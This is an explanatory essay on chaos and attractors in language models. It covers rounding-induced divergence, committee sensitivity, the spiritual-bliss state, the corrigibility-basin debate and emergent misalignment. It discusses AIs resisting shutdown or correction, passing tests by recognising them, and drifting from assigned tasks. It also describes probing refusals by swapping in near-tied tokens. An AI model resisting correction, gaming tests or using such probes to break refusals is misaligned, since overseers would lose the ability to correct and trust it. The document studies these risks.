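Even greedy decoding often gives different texts for the same prompt, because computers round their numbers. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts, and the order of addition depends on the type and number of GPUs and on the batch, the set of requests that they process together.

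In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model's two most likely next words were "know" and "have". In one run, their probabilities were 49.75 per cent for "know" and 43.91 for "have". In another, they were 46.64 for "know" and 46.65 for "have", so greedy decoding chose "have". The probabilities in the first run imply a gap of 0.125 between the two words' scores. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step was probably enough to turn the clear lead for "know" into a tie.

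Small numerical differences can have large effects. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU number and batch size. For one small reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, accuracy on a mathematics contest varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three of the contest's 30 problems. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared when the computation used the more precise 32-bit format. Models without long chains of thought varied by less than 2 points on the same contest. Their answers were far shorter, so there were fewer places where a small difference could change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picked.

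Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the number format, from BF16 to another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and the benchmark. They also recomputed the final scores in 32-bit precision, but only when the top two scores were close. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points, which is good evidence that near-ties cause much of the divergence.

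Engineers can remove this source of variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that always adds numbers in the same order, so that reruns match to the last bit even when the batch changes, though this has drawbacks. It guarantees that the same starting point leads to the same text, but we can't use that guarantee to predict what a slightly different starting point would lead to.

### Following a small difference through the network

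In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tested how small changes to the input affect DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without changing the prompt's words, they added a random perturbation of about 0.0004 to the numbers that represent them, large enough to stand out from rounding errors but too small to change the first token of the answer. They then generated text from the original and perturbed inputs with greedy decoding and compared the activations token by token.

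About 90 per cent of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first the two texts were identical, and the distance between their activations stayed small or shrank. Then a near-tie between possible next tokens was resolved differently in the two texts, and the distance jumped. The texts then diverged quickly until they were about as far apart as they could get.

Jaca and colleagues also measured which parts of the network enlarge a perturbation. Attention, which lets the network use earlier tokens to process later ones, can enlarge it, and so can the blocks that process each token separately. Normalisation steps, which rescale the activations, shrink it. Across the layers, a perturbation grew quickly at first, stayed level in the middle and shrank towards the end. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to its starting size.

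Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with chaos. They limited how many recent tokens the network could attend to. The texts diverged almost at once with a very short limit and late with a very long one, but with an intermediate limit they never diverged during the run. In that case, once the altered prompt was out of reach, the network was reading only tokens that were the same in both versions, so the difference disappeared. In a chaotic system, it would have kept growing on its own.

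Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied rounding errors within a single pass through the layers. They used Llama-3.1-8B with 200 prompts and GPT-OSS-20B with 20, half of them general questions and half harmful requests. They changed the input in tiny steps and recorded the last layer's activations, without generating long texts. The smallest changes were lost in rounding, so the output stayed exactly the same. Somewhat larger changes produced irregular jumps that came mostly from rounding errors. The output followed the input smoothly only when the changes were larger still. More precise number formats moved the boundaries between these three regimes but did not remove them.

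Islam and colleagues call the middle regime chaotic, and report that the output changed on average 260,000 to 8.8 million times as much as the input. These ratios are high because the input steps were tiny. Most steps changed nothing, and the total drift in the output was at most 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt type, the top token's average lead over the runner-up stayed the same to four decimal places, so the jumps would rarely have changed the next word. The top token changed more often around an input they constructed so that two tokens were almost tied. On a fine grid of tiny perturbations around that input, the top token differed in about 16 per cent of pairs of neighbouring points.

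Rounding noise of this kind also averages out. For one prompt, Islam and colleagues measured a sensitivity above 900, although the network's equations allow at most 615. When they averaged 100 passes with slightly different inputs, the measured sensitivity fell to about 600. They suspect that rounding errors cause many failures in systems of several AI agents, but they did not test any such system.

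### Committees of language models

Groups of models add another feedback loop, because each agent reads what the others have written. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studied committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, offered three options each. In every round, each agent received the scenario, a table of the committee's current preferences and the 15 most recent arguments, then wrote a new argument and divided its support among the options.

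In one experiment, Shimao and colleagues removed all randomness by running a committee of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single GPU with greedy decoding. Exact reruns of a discussion were identical. They then gave the committee each scenario in 20 wordings with the same meaning: the original, ten rephrasings and nine versions with different formatting. In nearly all scenarios, the preferences of committees given different wordings moved further apart over the rounds, and the wording often changed the final decision. When the agents judged the case once without discussion, the decision often depended less on the wording. Discussion therefore seems to add to a sensitivity that single models already have.

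In a separate experiment, Shimao and colleagues used commercial models over the internet and repeated the same discussion about 20 times with identical prompts at temperature 0. Even at this setting, the outputs of such services vary from run to run. For each round t, they averaged the five agents' preferences to get one point per run, then calculated D(t), the average distance between pairs of runs. Their divergence index is the slope of the best-fit line for log D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. If D(t) grows exponentially, the index works like a Lyapunov exponent, and the distance doubles every (ln 2)/index rounds. The table gives the results for one of the health scenarios.

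| Committee | Index per round | Doubling time in rounds | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 | 1.5-fold |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 | 2.5-fold |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 | 5.0-fold |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 | 2.4-fold |

The roles were a chair, who drew the discussion together, and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security. Assigning roles raised the index when all agents used the same model but lowered it in the mixed committee, so more diversity does not always reduce stability. Removing the chair's role reduced the index most.

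Shortening the agents' memory had a clearer effect. When the agents saw only the last three arguments instead of 15, the index fell in all four scenarios that Shimao and colleagues tested. It also fell in both scenarios where the memory was cut to a single argument. Differences therefore grow partly through the shared record of arguments, and designers can limit this by shortening the record.

The differences grow slowly. In the most stable committee, a difference would take 31 rounds to double, which is longer than the whole discussion. By comparison, a difference in the logistic map at r = 4 doubles at every step.

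A positive index also doesn't show that the growth is exponential, because any rising D(t) gives a positive slope. If each run receives a fresh random nudge every round and nothing amplifies these nudges, the runs drift apart as in a random walk, and D(t) grows with the square root of t. Fitting the same line to this curve over rounds 3 to 20 gives an index of 0.051, very close to the values for the two committees with roles. If D(t) grows in proportion to t, the index is 0.102, higher than any value in the table. With three options and 20 runs, D(t) also cannot exceed about 1, so even exponential growth would have to flatten out, and 18 rounds are too few to distinguish it from slower growth by the index alone.

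Random nudges are a realistic alternative explanation for the commercial models, whose rounding errors may differ at every call. The experiment without randomness avoids this problem, but its agents reread the reworded scenario in every round, so the wording acts more like a parameter than a starting value. Two rooms that both start at 15 degrees also drift apart if one thermostat is set to 20 and the other to 21, though neither room is chaotic. A cleaner test would change the wording in the first round only and give every committee the same text afterwards.

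Shimao and colleagues found that a committee that gives exactly the same answer every time may give a different one when someone reformats the question. This practical finding doesn't depend on chaos in the mathematical sense, which they do not claim to have proved.

### From one changed word to a changed decision

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai traced how this happens. They again used a committee of five Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agents with greedy decoding, which discussed how to finance universal health care. They replayed the discussion up to a chosen token, then displaced the activations in a late layer once, by an amount ranging from 0.1% to 100% of the activations' size. They then checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens.

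Whether the text branched depended on the token's margin, its lead in score over the runner-up. The text branched in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8 per cent) at low-margin tokens and in none of 2,560 at high-margin tokens. More than half of the 604 branches came from the largest displacement, which was not a small change. But with the two largest displacement sizes excluded, the text still branched in 142 of 3,840 low-margin trials and in none of 1,920 high-margin ones.

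The direction of the displacement mattered too. The text branched in 43 per cent of trials when Shimao and Khern-am-nuai pushed the activations towards a tie, but in 2.5 per cent when they pushed equally hard in the opposite direction. This is what one would expect if near-ties cause the branching.

All these trials used ten low-margin and five high-margin positions, from five messages, so they don't show how common such weak points are. The contrast between low-margin and high-margin positions also held in five other scenarios, where the text branched in 542 of 3,640 low-margin trials and 3 of 1,820 high-margin ones. It held in a smaller model too, and for meaningful words as well as punctuation.

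Most branches changed the discussion but not its result. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 of them to the end of round 20. The text remained different in all 15, but the committee's preferences or decision changed in only four, and its final decision changed in three of these. Sixteen replays without any displacement matched the original exactly, so the displacements caused the changes. Because the researchers had selected cases in which the text had already branched, three in 15 is not an estimate of how often a changed word changes a decision. They also did not compare the committee with a single model, so the study doesn't show that committees are more sensitive.

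### Are language models chaotic?

Only a deterministic system can be chaotic. A language model that samples randomly is deterministic only if every run uses the same random numbers, so the question mainly concerns greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding with a limited context must eventually repeat itself, because the context can hold only a finite number of different texts. Chaotic behaviour never repeats, so greedy decoding is not strictly chaotic. This is unimportant because with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a context of 3,000, the number of possible texts has more than 15,000 digits. Computer simulations of the logistic map must also repeat eventually, and people still use them to study chaos.

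Exponential growth is the main difficulty, because a Lyapunov exponent describes what happens to smaller and smaller differences, and two texts cannot differ by less than a token. Suppose that two runs start 0.002 apart, and that the first near-tie between candidate tokens close enough for this difference to change the outcome comes at token 40. The distance then jumps to about 1, a factor of 500, so the average growth rate is ln(500)/40, or 0.16 per token. If the runs start only 0.0005 apart, both may produce the same token at that near-tie, and they may not separate until another near-tie at token 300. The growth rate is then ln(2000)/300, or 0.025. In a chaotic system with an exponent of 0.16, starting four times closer would delay the separation by about nine tokens rather than 260. The measured rate therefore depends on the size of the perturbation and on where the near-ties occur, and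 no single exponent describes the whole system.

Jaca and colleagues ran into this problem when exponential curves generally fitted their distances poorly. They concluded that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent, so they instead reported the number of tokens before the first difference. They still think the model operates near the edge of chaos, partly because plots of when its activations return close to earlier values resemble plots for Lorenz's chaotic equations. This evidence on whole texts comes from one small model, and the resemblance is only qualitative.

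A language model can become chaotic without the step that picks a token. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) replaced that step by feeding back an average of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and kept the context at a fixed length so that the system could return to earlier states. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this loop settled into repeating cycles at some settings and was chaotic at others. In the smallest model, the cycles doubled in length, with the same ratio between successive doublings as in the logistic map.

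Jones also tested the exponents, which the committee studies could not do. Changing only the batch produced tiny rounding differences, and chaotic loops separated at about the time their exponents implied. The text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones. The layers of a language model can therefore amplify small differences enough to produce chaos. But Jones stresses that ordinary generation is a different system because its context grows. Nobody has measured the exponent of ordinary generation, so Farid lists it as an open problem.

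Some newer reasoning methods feed such averages back into the model. When Jones ran one of these methods on 256 school mathematics problems, changing the batch size changed 21 per cent of the answers, compared with 2.3 per cent for ordinary greedy decoding. The method worked badly in this model, which got at most 30 per cent of the problems right. In three stronger reasoning models, the method was either slightly less stable than ordinary sampling or no less stable.

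The experiments show that a rounding error or a harmless rewording can completely change a text, and sometimes a decision. This practical sensitivity does not establish chaos in the strict sense. A language model is more like a population that starts close to the edge of a basin of attraction, where a small push can change the state it settles into, than like the logistic map at r = 4, where every small difference soon grows large. The formula for the prediction horizon therefore cannot give the number of tokens over which a text is predictable, because it needs a single exponent.

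### What this means for safety tests

Many safety tests give a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how reliable this is for models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds and several temperatures. The average rate at which the decision flipped between runs rose from 7.8 per cent at temperature 0 to 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. A single run matched the verdict from several runs 92.5 per cent of the time. The study recommends at least three runs per prompt.

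Three runs are reasonable for finding out what a model usually does, but far too few for finding rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of runs, three runs will miss it 97 per cent of the time. A tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once.

Repeating a test helps only if the runs can differ. On a system without randomness, 300 reruns of the same prompt give the same text and count as one test. Users will phrase the request differently and the company may run the model on other hardware, so testers should vary the wording, the random seed and the number format used in the computation. To test a committee of agents, they should repeat the whole discussion, since testing each agent alone would miss the effects of their exchange of arguments.

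Such testing can still be useful despite this sensitivity. Like the long-run frequencies of the logistic map, the share of runs in which a model misbehaves may be stable even if no single run is predictable. Testers can also use near-ties to search for failures more efficiently. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai suggest checking the margins around important messages and following the branches that appear. For example, a tester could find points in a refusal where the second most likely word was nearly as likely as the first, substitute that word, and see whether the model still refuses.

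## Do AI systems have attractors, and is safe behaviour one?

Two runs of a language model can diverge at a single point where two next words are almost equally likely, and still end up in a similar place. Researchers have found that copies of a model left to talk to each other often drift to the same subject, and that a text rewritten many times settles into a repeating pattern. They call such patterns attractors. Some safety researchers hope that good behaviour is also an attractor, so that a slightly flawed AI would improve over time.

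### A test for attractors

For something to be an attractor, the system must reach it from many starting points and return to it after a disturbance. The stable fixed point of the logistic map at r = 2.8 meets both conditions.

A recurring ending meets only the first condition. Most phone calls end with a goodbye, however they begin, but if one caller remembers another question, the call goes on and nothing draws it back to the goodbye.

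The test is harder to apply to language models because their context keeps growing and never returns to an earlier state. Researchers therefore track a summary of the text, such as its topic, wording or embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). A text may settle by one measure and keep changing by another. The disturbance should also happen only once, but if it stays in the context, it influences every later step and works more like a changed parameter.

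### Spiritual bliss

The best-known candidate for an attractor in an AI system comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on the tests the company ran before releasing the models. Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions, such as telling them that they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it had not trained the model to behave this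 way.

The figure of 90 to 100 per cent refers only to the talk about consciousness. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) gives a similar figure for the whole progression, but Anthropic wrote only "most" for the later stages.

These conversations all began similarly, so they are weak evidence for the first condition. Anthropic's automated safety tests are better evidence because they gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. It still reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of cases. One of these conversations began with plans for a criminal network and ended in Buddhist-sounding verse. The basin therefore extends beyond idle conversation, though most tests did not end there.

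Anthropic did not report interrupting a blissful conversation to see whether it would resume, so the second condition remains untested. It did let some pairs end the conversation at any time. These pairs stopped after about seven turns. They discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had no spiritual exchange. The bliss state thus depended partly on an experimental rule that made each copy keep replying.

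Ko and Geiping relay a possible explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, in which each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than its partner and the small increases add up over many turns. This would be a reinforcing loop, but they note that the phenomenon is still poorly understood.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models for its 2026 Claude Mythos Preview system card, again running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The table shows the end states for which Anthropic reported a percentage.

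| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The bliss state disappeared entirely from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness also became a less common main subject, falling from 72 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations to fewer than 5 per cent of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In dynamical terms, each new model is a new rule, which can have different attractors. The tendency to lapse into repetition was more persistent across models. Even when the copies invented a small task at the start, they usually dropped it within a few turns.

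Spiritual talk is harmless in itself, but in the safety tests the model drifted away from its assigned task. A test of only a few turns would have missed the drift.

### Texts that go round in circles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler loop. A model paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds, seeing only the latest version each time. All eight models tended to alternate between two versions rather than drift further and further from the original wording. In one sentence about the US Senate, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in one round, "acts as a protection" in the next, and then "serves as a safeguard" again.

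Wang and colleagues measured this with a periodicity score:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. The score is 1 if every version is identical to the one two rounds earlier. Six of the models scored between 0.60 and 0.86 on English sentences. If each version differed from the one two rounds earlier as much as a fresh paraphrase differs from its source, the score would be about 0.32. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so the score alone does not prove a two-step cycle. But Wang and colleagues compared every version with every other, and found that the odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did the even-numbered ones.

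The cycle arises because each paraphrase has to differ from the text it replaces. If a model tends to produce one wording, and a second when the first is ruled out, it alternates between them because its input contains only the latest version. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version and asked for a text that differed from both, it cycled through three versions, as this explanation predicts.

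Paraphrasing comes closer to passing the test than the bliss state does. Each sentence has its own cycle, and the cycle's basin consists of different ways to express the same meaning. The cycle survived when Wang and colleagues switched at random between four instructions or alternated between four models. It also survived higher temperatures until the text became nonsense. When they altered 5 per cent of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Some of this drop may come from the alterations themselves.

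Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, also had a model paraphrase a text repeatedly but found no cycle. The text settled in one region of meaning. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues compared characters while Tacheny compared embeddings, and two wordings of one sentence have nearly the same embedding. When Tacheny told the same model to negate the text at every step, the text did not settle. The attractor is therefore a property of the whole loop, including the instruction, and not of the model alone.

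Some researchers use "attractor" more loosely. Chytas and Singh (2026) found that questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom produce nearly the same activations in one of a model's later layers (*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*). Different starting points do converge there, but this happens within a single pass through the network, and nothing keeps the activations in place as the next layers process them further.

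### Do models pull each other?

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in debates between models. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model, and an eighth held shorter debates with itself. They computed an embedding of every message and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remainder mostly reflected how a model argued. Debates between copies began in a shared region of the embedding space and then separated by model. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 rebutted its partner most. The pattern was similar when the debaters had no assigned side and when Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with other random seeds.

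This is reasonable evidence for the first condition, but one of the main statistics is weaker than it looks. The "basin separation score" is the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final messages. Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. However, the average squared distance between two groups always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical final messages would score 2. The evidence for separate regions has to come from the plots, the repeated runs and the paper's other statistics.

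Debates between different models show how firmly each one keeps its own style. Ko and Geiping measured how far a model moved from its usual endpoint, at 0, towards its partner's, at 1. GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67 of the way on average and Claude Haiku only 0.27. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation. The models' endpoints moved off the line between the two usual endpoints by about 80 per cent of its length, so the models did not simply blend. Because the partner kept talking until the last turn, the experiment cannot show whether a model would go back to its own style afterwards.

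### How hard is it to push a loop away?

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested the second condition directly. GPT-4o mini continued a text for 30 steps, with its earlier output included in the input at each step. Partway through, Kaplanski inserted between 5 and 400 tokens that looked like a natural continuation but took the text in a different direction. A program sorted the texts into clusters by their embeddings, and Kaplanski compared each run with a matching run that had no insertion.

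When about 40 tokens, or two sentences, were inserted, half of the disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their twins. However, about 35 per cent of undisturbed pairs also ended in different clusters, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. With 400 inserted tokens the share was about 67 per cent, so the insertion accounted for at most 32 percentage points. Off-topic text had no effect beyond this random variation.

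Lasting changes were rarer, and they depended on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36 per cent of the runs that received 400 tokens left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. When it kept everything, the share was about 50 per cent at 400 tokens and 75 to 80 per cent at 1,500.

Neither version cleanly measures an attractor's pull. A 400-token insertion is about 1,600 characters, or 13 per cent of the shorter memory, so most of what the model read just after the disturbance was still its own earlier text. The insertion dropped out of that memory completely within 10 to 15 steps. With the full history, it stayed in the context to the end and influenced every later step. Developers who choose how much an agent remembers are therefore also choosing how easily a single message can redirect it. Kaplanski points out that a short memory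 makes an agent hard to hijack but also hard to bring back once it has drifted.

Kaplanski also tested loops in which each new text replaces the old one. Nearly every insertion appeared to succeed, but only because the inserted text became the new state. When the insertion was only part of the model's input, 12 to 32 per cent of runs switched.

All of this evidence comes from two small models by one company, and the clusters group similar texts but have not been shown to be basins of attraction. If a third of identical starts end in different clusters because of random variation, the starting point does not fix the outcome, and any basins lack sharp boundaries. Language-model loops have attractors in the loose sense that some patterns often return after a small disturbance, though a new instruction, memory rule or model can remove them.

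### The argument for a basin of corrigibility

The alignment argument applies the idea of an attractor to a different system, whose state is an AI's goals and design rather than a text. Each step is a new version that developers build, increasingly with help from the AI itself. A conversation that keeps returning to a topic is therefore not evidence that an AI's goals would return to a particular state.

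An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, lets people switch it off, keeps them informed and does not resist changes to its goals. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that an AI that starts out roughly corrigible would tend to become more so. The usual worry is that an AI will protect whatever goals it has and build successors that share them, so an early mistake persists or grows. Christiano replies that a corrigible AI would want its successors to share its overseers' preferences rather than its own. Even if it understood those preferences imperfectly, it could tell that the overseers would like it to understand them better. Developers would then not need to get an AI's values exactly right at the first attempt, which Christiano compares to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a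 balance beam.

The argument needs five premises:

1. A roughly corrigible AI knows its overseers well enough to tell that they want its flaws repaired.
2. It acts on this knowledge, both when people modify it and when it helps to build its successors.
3. The AI and its overseers can find the flaws that matter.
4. They repair flaws faster than training and growing abilities create new ones.
5. The first such AI starts inside the basin, and no single change throws a later version out.

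Christiano argues mainly for the first two premises. An AI does not need a detailed model of human values to predict that people who press an off switch want the machine to turn off, or that they do not want to be deceived. Such predictions should also become easier as AI systems become more capable. The first premise is therefore strong, but the second is harder to establish, because an AI may correctly predict what its overseers want without aiming to do it.

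Christiano describes the argument as informal and notes several limits. Some small changes to an AI would take it out of the basin, so developers have to design systems in which such changes are unlikely. An AI that accepts correction only because it happens to share its overseers' long-term values is outside the basin, since a slight difference in values would make it their opponent. And if an AI learns corrigibility from training, what it learned may fail in unfamiliar situations.

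A small calculation shows why the third and fourth premises matter. Suppose each new version of an AI removes half of the existing visible flaws, then adds one visible flaw and one hidden flaw. The number of visible flaws, v, follows the rule v → 0.5v + 1, which settles at 2 from any starting point. The number of hidden flaws rises by one with each version. The test results look like those of a system at a stable fixed point, while the total number of flaws keeps growing. The system is stable only with respect to visible flaws, but a basin needs a pull in every direction in which changes occur.

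### Flaws that nobody can see

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, disputes the third premise. He compares AI developers to engineers who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will soon fix every leak that appears on the lake. Further tests there will reveal nothing new, so they will need a theory of waves, salt and ageing metal to find the remaining weaknesses.

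Some of an AI's flaws may appear only after it has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. Gillen compares this to a person whose ambition never occurs to them until it becomes achievable, so neither they nor anyone else could have found it earlier. An AI may likewise be unable to report such a flaw in advance, however willing it is to help. Common training methods make this worse, because developers often respond to bad behaviour by training the model against examples of it. The behaviour stops, but they can't tell whether they removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test.

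One reply is that developers can improve every part of the process. They can look inside models for problems that behaviour does not reveal, read the reasoning that models write out, and increase an AI's abilities slowly while testing it at each step. Gillen agrees that this would help somewhat, but expects the benefit to run out early. An AI's written reasoning can't contain a motive that the AI does not yet have. By the time the AI discovers that it would rather not accept correction, it might be capable enough to recognise the tests and pass them.

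The objection shows that the basin is not guaranteed, but Gillen goes further and considers this path almost certain to fail. Gillen reached that estimate by imagining flaws that tests would miss and judging how plausible each one is, and admits that this method could overstate the risk. How many such flaws real systems have is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how good the tools for finding them become.

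### Does pursuing goals push an AI out?

Another objection concerns the second premise. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off or changed, since either would make it less likely to succeed. If this incentive grows with the AI's abilities, it works against the pull towards corrigibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a related worry that an AI might accept correction while it is weak, then reach extreme conclusions when it reconsiders the principle once it is more intelligent.

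Christiano answers that the pressure comes from long-term goals. An AI that acts on what its overseers want at each moment has no such goal to protect, and they want to be able to switch it off. He also expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a separate rule that the AI could reconsider. Max Harms, another safety researcher, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal would compete with it. Gillen sees a tension in this plan. When such an AI helps to design its successor, only the human's wishes keep it from making changes of its own, so it has an incentive to let the human make certain mistakes. Harms's design therefore also includes a strict preference against manipulating people.

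These replies work for an AI that has the intended motives, but they don't show that training produces such an AI. Commercial AI agents pursue tasks that last hours or days, which may teach them to care about outcomes as well as instructions.

Anthropic's tests of its own models give a small hint of the tension. Anthropic showed four Claude models the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave, and asked each of them 25 times which provision was the weakest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose corrigibility in 80 per cent of their answers, and Opus 4.6 chose it in 40 per cent. They said that asking a model to defer to oversight while hoping that it agrees with the reasons is unstable. Mythos Preview usually chose another provision, but all four models named corrigibility when Anthropic asked what made them most uncomfortable. These answers are not evidence that the models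 would resist correction, because Christiano would expect a roughly corrigible AI to point out a weakness when asked.

### Evidence from training

A small flaw in fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model a little further, can affect behaviour well beyond the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the answers did not mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The first model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant it was, and not only how to write bad code.

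In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why the model does not learn only the narrow misbehaviour. To train models that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, they had to penalise changes to the models' answers on other subjects. The general form of misbehaviour fitted the training data better than the narrow form. It was also more stable, in that it lost less of this fit when they disturbed what the model had learned.

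This counts against a simple picture in which a nearly good model drifts back towards good behaviour, since a narrow fault in the training data spread instead of shrinking. But it does not show that bad behaviour is an attractor for a model in use, because the harmful examples pushed the model throughout training and its parameters stopped changing when training stopped. The damage was also easy to undo. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. If small amounts of data can move a model in either direction, neither state has a deep basin under fine-tuning.

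The same mechanism could also help safety, if good behaviour spreads as readily as bad. Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. When they trained models directly on cases like those in the test, test scores improved but results on separate audits did not. Gillen warns about this pattern, in which developers remove the visible fault and leave its cause. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

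Christiano's argument centres on the model helping to repair itself, but in all these experiments people chose the training data and the model had no part in the repair. Harms told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been essentially no empirical follow-up work on making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Researchers could test for the basin more directly by planting different flaws in several models, telling the overseers about only some of the flaws, and letting each model help train its successor. If both the known and the hidden flaws shrank over several generations, that would be evidence for a basin. If only the known flaws shrank, the repair would be coming from the overseers.

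## What happens when many AI systems react to one another?

An AI agent that learns alone can learn what works by trial and error, because its task stays the same while it learns. When several agents learn at once, the best action for each depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing. The group is then a dynamical system whose state is every agent's current strategy and whose rule is the way the agents revise their strategies. The strategies may never settle, even if each agent is very simple.

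### Rock, paper, scissors

The standard equation for this kind of learning comes from biology. Suppose that many trading programs each use one of several strategies, and let xᵢ be the share of programs that use strategy i. The replicator equation gives the rate at which that share changes:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here fᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i against the strategies now in use, and f̄ is the average payoff of all the programs. A strategy spreads if its payoff is above average and declines if it is below. The equation also describes a single player who gradually shifts towards moves that have worked well, and xᵢ is then how often the player makes move i.

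Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and call the three shares r, p and s. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns s − p. The average payoff f̄ is zero, because every win is someone else's loss. The three equations are therefore

dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r)

If half of the programs play rock and a quarter play each of the others, paper grows and scissors declines. Once paper is common, scissors grows, and after that rock does. The shares would stay constant only if each were one third, but they can never reach that balance point because the product r·p·s does not change. Its proportional growth rate is (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r), which is zero. The product starts at 0.031 and would have to be 0.037 at the balance point, so each share swings between 0.19 and 0.50 forever. There is no attractor, since starting closer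 to the balance point gives a smaller loop.

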